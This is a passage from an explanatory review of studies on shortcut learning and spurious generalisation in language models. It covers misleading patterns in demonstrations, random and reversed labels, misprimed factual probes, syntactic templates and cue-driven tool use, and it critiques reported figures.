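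Anthropic's models, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher did worse on this task as they got larger, whereas PaLM improved steadily and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Performance fell below chance near 10²² FLOPs on Hindsight Neglect, but not on this task.

Pattern Match Suppression has no demonstrations in its standard form. Each prompt contains a pattern and an explicit instruction that conflicts with continuing it. In one version, the model is told to complete a series of six symbols alternating between A and B "but ending unexpectedly". The prompt supplies the first five symbols, A, B, A, B, A, and the model chooses the sixth. The intended answer is A, since B would continue the pattern. The word "unexpectedly" is somewhat vague, but human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every question they were given.

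All the models did poorly. The smallest ones usually got some questions right, possibly because they were worse at spotting the pattern. Most larger models scored zero, meaning they continued the pattern every time. GPT-4's results were mixed, and PaLM's scores fell as the model got larger and did not recover.

Wei and colleagues found that adding one solved example to the prompt changed the trend on Pattern Match Suppression, so that PaLM's accuracy fell and then rose with model size. When the example also included the reasoning, accuracy rose with size throughout. The example helped because its answer broke the pattern, which ruled out the wrong rule. The ten bets in Hindsight Neglect could not rule out the wrong rule there, because the outcome of each bet matched the quality of the decision.

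### Shortcuts in ordinary language

Planting a trigger lets an experimenter compare results for the same review with and without it. But planted triggers are rarer and cruder than natural patterns. Few reviews end with "This is a shortcut.", and a natural pattern is seldom a fixed phrase in a fixed place, unrelated to the meaning. Tang and colleagues also found noticeable drops when the trigger was biblical or Shakespearean style, which is closer to a realistic pattern. Even so, their figures don't show how often an ordinary prompt will mislead a model.

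Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a set of tests called Shortcut Suite around more natural patterns. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The suite covers six shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How the test creates it |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The hypothesis reuses words from the premise: "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer" |
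| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise that means something different on its own |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "the student waited" from a sentence beginning with "unless" |
| Negation | The hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" |
| Position | Phrases such as "red is red" come repeatedly before or after the relevant text |
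| Style | The premise is in biblical English |

The test sentences contain these patterns, but nobody planted them in the demonstrations. The suite therefore mainly measures biases a model already has before it is prompted. Demonstrations can still strengthen those biases. On constituent questions where the right answer was "not entailed", GPT-3.5 scored 40.2% without demonstrations and 9.3% with three ordinary ones. With demonstrations taken from the shortcut datasets, it scored 35.0%.

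Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models use shortcuts more. The evidence is clearest for LLaMA2-Chat when it was given demonstrations. The table shows its accuracy on questions where the right answer was "not entailed". In the last column, the demonstrations included a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

| Shortcut | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B with chain of thought |
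|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% | 66.2% |
| Subsequence | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% | 54.0% |
| Constituent | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% | 38.4% |

The trend disappeared without demonstrations. The 13B model did worst on subsequence and constituent questions, scoring 6.0% and 0.8%, while the 70B model did better than the 7B model on both. GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 on most of these questions. Together with Tang and colleagues' results, this suggests that the effect of size depends on the model family, the shortcut and the prompt.

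Chain of thought helped, but less than it appears to in the table. Without it, the 70B model answered "entailed" to almost everything in these three sets, so it got nearly all the entailed questions right. With it, accuracy on the entailed constituent questions fell from 99.6% to 78.9%. Averaged over entailed and non-entailed questions, accuracy rose by about 8 points for constituent, 10 for subsequence and 20 for lexical overlap.

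A similar problem affects the claim that ChatGLM3-6B was the model most affected by shortcuts. With demonstrations, it scored 100% on every set of entailed questions and 0% on every set of non-entailed ones. But it scored 35.6% on the standard questions, where always giving the same answer would score about 33%. It may have been answering "entailed" whatever the sentences were.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of the overlap shortcut by measuring how much worse models did on non-entailed questions than on entailed ones. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions, had a gap of 32 points with no demonstrations and 40 points with sixteen. LLaMA-7B itself had a gap of only 1 point with sixteen. Sun and colleagues concluded that models acquire such shortcuts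 during instruction training. However, LLaMA-7B got just 57% of the questions right, so it may have been unable to use either rule consistently.

### Evidence from newer models

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA 2, which are far weaker than current models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so its figures are best read as describing earlier models.

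Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the experiments on the prize tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They varied the length of the reasoning instead of the size of the model, and found little sign that longer reasoning worsened performance on these tasks.

They did find such a decline on new tasks. In one, models had to say how many fruits there were when the prompt mentioned two, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant calculations. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In another, models had to predict grades without any examples, and longer reasoning led some of them to shift from sensible assumptions to plausible but misleading features. Adding examples largely corrected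 this. Chain of thought reduced reliance on shortcuts in Shortcut Suite, but these results show that more reasoning doesn't always help.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a design similar to that of Tang and colleagues, but puts the misleading signal in the training data. The signal agrees with the correct answer throughout training but no longer does in the test. In the test, models trained to write out a chain of thought often gave the answer the signal indicated. The experiment measures this with a *shortcut rate*, the share of test questions on which the model's answer matches the signal. When there are many possible answers, this rate is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because a model can be wrong without having followed the shortcut.

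## Experiments with ambiguous examples and wrong labels

Tang and colleagues, and the entrant who wrote the ten bets, decided beforehand which rule counted as wrong. Si and colleagues instead measured which of two equally supported rules a model followed, then tried to switch it to the other. Whether a switch is possible depends partly on how much the model uses the labels in its prompt, which other researchers have tested by making the labels random or reversing them.

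### Which rule models prefer

Each prompt in Si and colleagues' main experiment had 16 demonstrations, labelled 0 or 1 so that the labels gave no hint of the task. The disambiguating test had 1,200 inputs, and the researchers averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations.

Besides reviews, they used online comments (toxic or not), pairs of sentences (the first entails the second or doesn't) and yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each case they set the dataset's standard rule against several rivals, such as the length of the text or whether two sentences share the same words. In January 2023 they tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy on the standard rule, averaged over its rivals.

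| Standard rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Entailment between sentences | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Answer to a question | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment, and neither had a clear preference on toxic comments. On the two tasks with pairs of texts, the base model leaned towards the rival features and the instruction-tuned model towards the standard rule. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. The two models also differed in their pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training.

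The averages have important exceptions. When sentiment competed with topic, as in the film and restaurant example, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 92.4% of the time but davinci only 56.1%. On sentence pairs, the feature davinci followed most often was genre (for example, government documents or fiction), at 88.5%, though genre is hardly a superficial feature. Davinci also followed word overlap 69.5% of the time, but it followed entailment slightly more often than the presence of a negation word.

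A model may also score low on entailment because it can't judge entailment and can only use the rival feature. This may be true of davinci, whose answers matched entailment on only 53.2% of the test pairs even when half the demonstrations contradicted the rival feature.

These results are compatible with the finding by Sun and colleagues that instruction-trained models rely more on word overlap, because a model can follow entailment most of the time and still make most of its mistakes by answering "entailed". When entailment and overlap disagreed, text-davinci-002's answers matched entailment 60.8% of the time and overlap the other 39.2%. Sun and colleagues instead compared performance on entailed and non-entailed pairs, all with overlapping words. Without demonstrations, ChatGPT got 72.2% of the pairs right, but it scored 26.3 points lower on the non-entailed pairs than on the entailed ones.

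### Attempts to change the preference

Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering a model towards a chosen feature, applying each one separately:

- **Meaningful labels.** They replaced the digits with words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- **An instruction.** They began the prompt with a description of the task, for example to predict whether a review is longer than 40 words.
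- **Explanations.** They followed each demonstration's text with a fixed sentence that gave the reason for its label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark."
- **Disambiguating examples.** They replaced half the demonstrations with examples on which the two features disagree, labelled according to the chosen feature.

The next table shows how far each method moved the models towards the rival feature, in percentage points averaged over features and datasets.

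| Method | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the rival feature at the start | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions helped the instruction-tuned model but not the base model. For text-davinci-002, explanations worked best, but they raised accuracy on the chosen feature only to 64.3%. With disambiguating examples, its accuracy was 51.6%, close to an even split between the two rules, even though eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the other rule. After eight such examples, a strictly Bayesian predictor with an assumed label error rate of 10% would multiply the odds for the chosen rule by 9⁸, or about 43 million.

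Si and colleagues conclude that these methods work best when a model has little bias or already favours the intended feature, and that strong biases are hard to change with them. The results on reviews suggest a more complicated explanation. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed each competing feature instead of sentiment.

| Rival to sentiment | Start | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
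|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

The model started with a strong bias against topic, yet three of the methods reversed it almost completely. A strong bias therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods worked less well on the other features. Length, capitals and punctuation differ from topic in having little to do with meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that models find features like word overlap harder to recognise, and the same may be true of these. One could test this with a prompt in which final punctuation predicts the label and sentiment doesn't. If the model still failed, the problem would be recognising the feature rather than preferring sentiment.

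Some of the variation may come from the hints. The labels for length were "short" and "long", whereas those for punctuation were "period" and "other", which are much less informative about the task. The 49.5% for punctuation with explanations is also ambiguous, since always giving the same label would score 50%.

### A needless question

Ambiguous demonstrations can also affect how a model behaves in conversation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. The prompt first described a computer that handles expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the value of any unknown and gives the result once it has all the values. It then included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked two questions before answering.

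At least three rules fit these dialogues. They differ in how many questions the computer should ask when the number of unknowns changes:

| Unknowns | Ask about each unknown | Always ask twice | Ask about each unknown, but always at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers tested Gopher on all four cases, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, so it was not simply asking two questions every time. With no unknowns, it tended to ask an unnecessary question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied "6", answered 8, which matches the last column.

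Shah and colleagues call the error *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Gopher evidently kept its arithmetic, since in the published samples it answered 6 + 2, 9 − 8 and −5 + 2 correctly after asking needless questions. The definition requires only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent one internally. A simpler description is that Gopher reproduced a pattern in the ten dialogues, which all had a question straight after the user's request.

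The prompt in this case indicated the intended rule, since its introduction covered expressions with no unknowns. Only the examples left them out. Adding a sample dialogue with no unknowns would contradict the rule of always asking something, but the punctuation results show that contradicting a rule doesn't always stop a model from following it.

### Random labels

A disambiguating example works by pairing an input with a particular label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported that this pairing often hardly matters. The researchers tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points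 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Prompts could still help even when every label was wrong. With such prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, but lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks.

Demonstrations can help a model even when their labels are wrong. A prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" at random still shows that the inputs are film reviews and that one of two words should follow each of them. A model that has learned from its training text to associate admiring reviews with the word "positive" can then do the task, even though the labels in the prompt don't show that association.

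Min and colleagues tested these contributions by removing them one at a time. They also read a model's answer in two ways. The *direct* method chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability after the input. The *channel* method chooses the label that makes the input most probable when the label comes first.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most cases |
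| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The first two changes are measured against demonstrations with random labels, so they show what the prompt still contributed when inputs were no longer paired with their correct labels. Min and colleagues concluded that a model may ignore the task its demonstrations define and rely on what it learned in pre-training. They thought their findings suggested that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning is defined strictly as learning a relation between inputs and labels.

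If all models ignored how inputs are paired with labels, disambiguating examples would not help, and a pattern planted in the demonstrations would do no harm. Tang and colleagues' trigger sentences did considerable harm, so the OPT models must have used at least some of the pairings.

### Why the results on random labels conflict

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that Min and colleagues' averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the share of correct labels in the prompt, *s*, on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, *y*:

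*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s*.

The slope *β*₁ measures how sensitive a model is to the correctness of the labels. In their set-up it averaged as much as 0.309, so making all the labels wrong would lower performance by about 31 percentage points. The slope was slightly negative on some datasets and reached 0.815 on one hate-speech dataset. Min and colleagues had themselves noted a case that differed sharply from their average, in which GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on financial news.

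A second measure compares the value of correct labels with the value of having demonstrations at all:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

If these accuracies were 80%, 74% and 60%, the ratio would be 6/20, or 0.3. Replacing the correct labels with random ones would then remove 30% of the benefit of the demonstrations.

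Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity was low mainly on tasks the models could barely do. This weakens the claim that models ignore labels, because a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Sensitivity was also lower when the answer was read with the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for some of their main results, than with the direct method.

When one label is much more common than another, corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears in the prompt, which can itself alter a model's answers. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets, including hate speech, with equal numbers of each label. The average slope fell but was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

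Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argued that accuracy is too coarse a measure. Suppose random labels reduce the probability that a model gives to the right answer from 95% to 60%. With two labels, the model still chooses correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the logarithm of the probability falls from −0.05 to −0.51.

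They therefore measured the average logarithm of the probability of the right label on nine tasks, using models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Random labels made the largest Llama 2 model worse on every task. Its average fell by 0.51 on film reviews, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.6. It fell by 0.80 on news topics but only 0.04 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Smaller models also did worse in almost every case where correct demonstrations had made them better than guessing.

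Kossen and colleagues offer several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues always used 16 demonstrations, whereas the damage from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. Some of their tasks may also have been too hard for the models.

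Kossen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a relation that could not have been in its training data. They used private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models identify who wrote each one. The training data could have covered author identification in general, but not these two people's writing styles. All but one of the models did better than chance. Since the models could learn the styles only from the labelled examples, this is direct evidence against the claim that models never learn a new relation from a prompt.

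### Reversed and meaningless labels

Reversed labels give evidence for the opposite of the intended rule, whereas random labels only remove the evidence for it. If every positive review in a prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a model that follows its demonstrations should reverse its answers too. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this with several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Small models kept to the usual meanings of the labels, while large ones could override them.

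Kossen and colleagues disagree with both parts of that account. In their tests, small models did change their predictions when the labels were reversed. Large models learned the reversed labels well enough to beat chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The largest Llama 2 model also showed this gap. An instruction explaining the reversal helped at first, but the benefit disappeared with more demonstrations.

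The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding a prior. A model can reverse most of its answers, and so succeed when measured by accuracy, while its probabilities still show the influence of training. The two groups also used different models. Kossen and colleagues think more demonstrations would be unlikely to close the gap, but they could not test this because their prompts had already reached the models' input limit. Many newer models accept far longer prompts, and the experiments left out models trained on human feedback, so the plateau may not apply to current systems.

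Labels with no relevant meaning don't conflict with what a model learned in training. When Kossen and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, models learned either assignment about equally well, though more slowly than the normal labels and faster than the reversed ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues used pairs such as "foo" and "bar", and report that the ability to learn them emerges mainly in larger models. Instruction training improved this ability, but it increased the models' reliance on the usual meanings of labels even more.

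The words used as labels can introduce a shortcut. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT 32 demonstrations and asked it whether one sentence entailed another with overlapping words. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", it scored 26.7 points lower on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones. With the arbitrary codes "A4" and "B6" instead, the gap shrank to 1 point and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.5%. With only four demonstrations, however, accuracy with the codes was 44.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The codes removed a misleading association, but the model then had to learn from the examples what each label meant.

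Even when a model learns from the labels, it doesn't weigh them all equally. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of normally labelled demonstrations followed by an equal number with reversed labels, or the same two runs in the opposite order. The models' predictions favoured whichever labelling came second.

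## Tests of wording that resembles training text

A model can make a spurious generalisation even when its prompt contains no demonstrations, because the wording triggers an association from training. Memo Trap, another winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, tests this by asking the model to end famous phrases in an unfamiliar way. The first studies of the problem used simple factual questions.

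### Early tests with facts

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) reported in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that they could recover facts surprisingly well from models such as BERT, which fills in a hidden word in a sentence. Their test set, LAMA, consists largely of sentences with a gap, such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___".

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) altered these sentences in two ways. First they added a negation. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of LAMA questions, the larger version of BERT kept its first choice after negation 45% of the time, and one version of an older model, ELMo, did so 89% of the time. An unchanged answer isn't always an error, because if BERT names the wrong birthplace for someone, the same answer makes the negated sentence true.

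Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles negation badly because negated sentences are much rarer in training text. But when they trained a new BERT on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, it memorised both kinds and still got only about 20% of unseen sentences right, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

They also put a misleading word, called a *misprime*, in front of the sentence. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". The table shows results for 7,034 questions that BERT had answered correctly without a misprime.

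| Misprime | Example | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___" | 22.1 |
| Right answer to another question of the same kind | "Somalia? Munich is located in ___" | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in ___" | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?", then remarks such as "Good to know." | 41.2 |

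A misprime puts the wrong word in the prompt, but its effect depends on training, because it misleads BERT most when BERT already gave that word a fairly high probability. Negation is a clearer example of an association from training, because only what BERT has learned about birds suggests flying in "Birds cannot ___".

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, asked how much of BERT's success came from the subject of the sentence and how much from the rest of the wording. LAMA's answers are uneven, with a few cities accounting for many of the birthplaces. Cao and colleagues built a second test set in which every answer to a given kind of question was equally common. The five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the questions, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. Its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on LAMA. (Some of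 the drop may have a simpler cause, if the new set contained more obscure facts.)

They also hid the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions for the second gap had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was visible. Much of what BERT predicted therefore came from the wording alone. BERT could even do better with a prompt about the wrong relation. It predicted people's places of work correctly 40.3% of the time with "was born in" and only 11.0% of the time with "used to work in", because the first wording led it to guess cities that happened to be common answers in LAMA.

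This evidence concerns BERT's predictions, which Cao and colleagues did not trace to particular training text. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) causally linked predictions to properties of the training data.

### Instructions for a different task

The wording of a prompt may also suggest a task to the model regardless of the instruction. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this by asking models to decide whether one sentence entails another. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for the text around the sentences. Some gave a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that"), and others were misleading ("is this a sports news?") or irrelevant (a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long).

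T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78% without demonstrations, both with a proper instruction and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question as written would have scored 52.7%. This was one of the more extreme cases, and on average T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind.

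When the prompt included 16 labelled examples, GPT-3's accuracy was practically the same with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions. This is less worrying than the result for T0++, because the examples showed what the task was, and a person might also trust 16 consistent examples over one odd instruction. Webson and Pavlick found the same insensitivity in several smaller models, but those models were trained on the examples, so the results don't concern in-context learning.

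It is also unclear how T0++ acquired this behaviour, since its developers excluded all entailment datasets and prompts from its instruction training. It may have learned from other tasks to compare the content of two passages when a yes-or-no question follows them, but the experiment did not test this. Accuracy was much lower without any template text, so Webson and Pavlick reject the idea that models simply ignore it.

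### Related words

Associations between individual words can interfere with much simpler tasks. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models short lists and asked whether a given word was on them. If the list is hearts, diamonds and clubs, "spades" and "North" are both absent, but "spades" often appears with the listed words in ordinary text.

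In 1.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported that the missing member of such a set was present, compared with 0.6% for an outside word. Five of the seven models made more errors with the missing member than with an outside word. The exceptions were the two largest, both Llama models with 70 billion parameters, whose error rates for the two kinds of word were almost equal and below 0.1%.

Familiar words can also help a model, and its reliance on them then shows only when they are removed. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took logic puzzles about family trees and replaced relations such as "parent" with symbols such as "r1". The prompt still contained the rules needed for the answer. The models, mainly ChatGPT and GPT-4, reasoned much better when the words agreed with common sense than when the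 puzzle used symbols or contradicted common sense.

Part of that difference may arise because the symbols are hard to read, since models did even worse with random strings such as "lnqgv". However, replacing the people's names with symbols had little effect, which suggests that the meaning of the relation words mattered.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The grammatical shape of a sentence can be a misleading cue too. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They created an association between templates and subjects as follows:

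1. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia facts, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation (a place's country, a work's genre and so on).
2. They gave each relation its own template and filled it with neutral words, so that the sentence said only that the two names were connected.
3. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The model had to supply the second name.
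4. They tested the models with each relation's own template and with one borrowed from another relation, in five wordings.

The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The sample wordings are those for the country relation.

| Wording | Sample | Own template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 40% |
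| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different template | "a fundamental association exists between" | 84% | 50% |

With the training wording, borrowing a template lowered accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points across the three model sizes, each tested with and without prior instruction training. Larger models were affected at least as much.

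Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, but their results only partly support this. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the controlled experiment, nonsense with the right grammatical template produced the correct answer at most 28% of the time, so the template was rarely enough by itself. The antonyms are also a weak test of meaning. "Lack a detachment" means to be attached, so the sample sentence hardly reverses the original.

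The neutral wording also doesn't specify which relation the writer wants. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could continue in many ways, and during training the template was the best available clue to the relation, so it is reasonable for a model to complete the genre template with a genre. The experiment shows that models readily learn to link a template with a relation and that the link persists when the subject changes, but it doesn't show that the template would override an explicit question about Paris's country.

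Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. They classed a combination of text and template as "in-domain" if the model had answered it correctly in the original wording, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. When they replaced words in sentiment prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on in-domain prompts and 48% on cross-domain ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Sorting the prompts this way made some gap likely, because a model will usually do better on a slight rewording of a prompt it answered correctly than on a slight rewording of one it got wrong, whatever the reason for the error. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

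### Agents that search when they see a tag

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a misleading association that affects a model's action instead of its answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and the training rewarded it for correct final answers. In each run, one kind of question carried a cue that was irrelevant to which tool it needed. For example, every factual question might begin with "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]".

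On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the cue and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. The cue changed the search rate by only 0.1 points before training, and by 1.4 points in a model trained without cues. The association therefore came from the training on cued questions.

Accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without, since the model could search needlessly and still solve the problem. Someone who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the needless searches.

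Yang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding cues such as "[CODE]" to the maths problems and testing on factual questions. Needless use of Python was hardly higher than in models trained without the cue. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They attribute the small effect to the model not having learned to use Python effectively, which left it with no reliable behaviour to associate with the cue.

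The code cues might instead have been too weak, so the researchers also swapped the two sets of cues. The table shows the percentage-point change in needless tool use when the cue was present, for three cues and two test sets.

| Cue during training | On factual questions (effect on searches) | On maths problems (effect on Python use) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the tool the task needs | 7.7 to 39.2 | −0.3 to 5.2 |
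| Suggests the other tool | 0.0 to 3.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 |

Large effects appeared only when the model had both learned the task and received a cue that suited the tool, so learning the task was not enough by itself. The evidence that learning was necessary is indirect, because the researchers observed the difference in learning but did not cause it. A stronger test would continue the maths training until the model improved, then check whether the code cues began to work. Each result comes from a single training run of one fairly small model.

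The link also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with factual questions. For a cue about answer format, the effect on searches in harder maths problems was 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training examples were factual, but disappeared at 70%. Yang and colleagues do not establish whether other cues have a similar threshold.

### Removing the demonstrations

In most of these experiments the test prompt had no demonstrations, which settles whether a pattern in them caused the error. When a prompt does contain demonstrations, a tester can separate the two sources by measuring the effect of a suspicious cue twice:

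1. Keep the demonstrations, and compare the error rate on the same test inputs with and without the cue.
2. Remove the demonstrations and repeat the comparison.

Suppose the cue raises errors from 10% to 50% with the demonstrations and from 15% to 40% without them. The effect is 40 points with the demonstrations and 25 without. The 25 points don't depend on the demonstrations, which suggests they come from training, while the other 15 appear only when the demonstrations are present. The triggers that Tang, Kong and colleagues planted had little effect unless they were also in the demonstrations, so the models had evidently learned that association from the prompt.

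The demonstrations may still have produced the extra 15 points either by teaching the model a new association or by strengthening an old one, as they seem to have done for GPT-3.5 in Shortcut Suite. Removing the demonstrations also takes away other useful information. When Cao and colleagues added ten examples to each question, BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, mainly because the examples showed what type of answer to give, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in the ranking about as often as it moved down.

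A tester can reduce this problem by adding a third prompt that keeps the same number and kind of demonstrations but breaks the link between the cue and the label. If the cue's effect stays the same, the pattern in the original demonstrations did not cause it. To trace the effect to a particular stage of training, the tester needs versions of the model from before and after that stage, as Yang and colleagues had.

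## Studies that vary format and example order

*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's answers when the prompt's form changes but its meaning does not. For example, the comma between two demonstrations normally carries no information about the task, so if replacing it with a semicolon changes a model's answers, the model has responded to something other than the prompt's meaning. Researchers have measured prompt sensitivity by varying separators, capitalisation, phrasing and the order of the demonstrations.

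### How a sensitivity study works

Most of these studies follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a set of test questions with known answers.
2. Write several versions of the prompt that differ in form but not in meaning.
3. Run the model on the same questions with every version.
4. Report how much the results differ, often as the *spread*, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

The table shows invented results for ten reviews and three separators.

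| Separator between demonstrations | Reviews classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New line | 1 to 8 | 80% |
| Semicolon | 3 to 10 | 80% |
| Hash sign | 1 to 5 | 50% |

Accuracy averages 70% across the three separators, with a spread of 30 percentage points. The new line and the semicolon have the same accuracy, but the model's answers differ between them on four of the ten reviews (1, 2, 9 and 10). Only reviews 3, 4 and 5 get the same result with all three separators. For someone who cares about a particular review, this last figure matters more than the average or the spread.

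A spread also depends on how many versions the researchers try, because adding a version can widen it but cannot narrow it. A single bad version can account for the whole spread.

### Early results on labels, order and format

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate before use*, described three biases that affect which label a model chooses:

- **Majority-label bias** favours the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations.
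- **Recency bias** favours the labels of the demonstrations nearest the end of the prompt.
- **Common-token bias** favours label words that are common in the model's training text.

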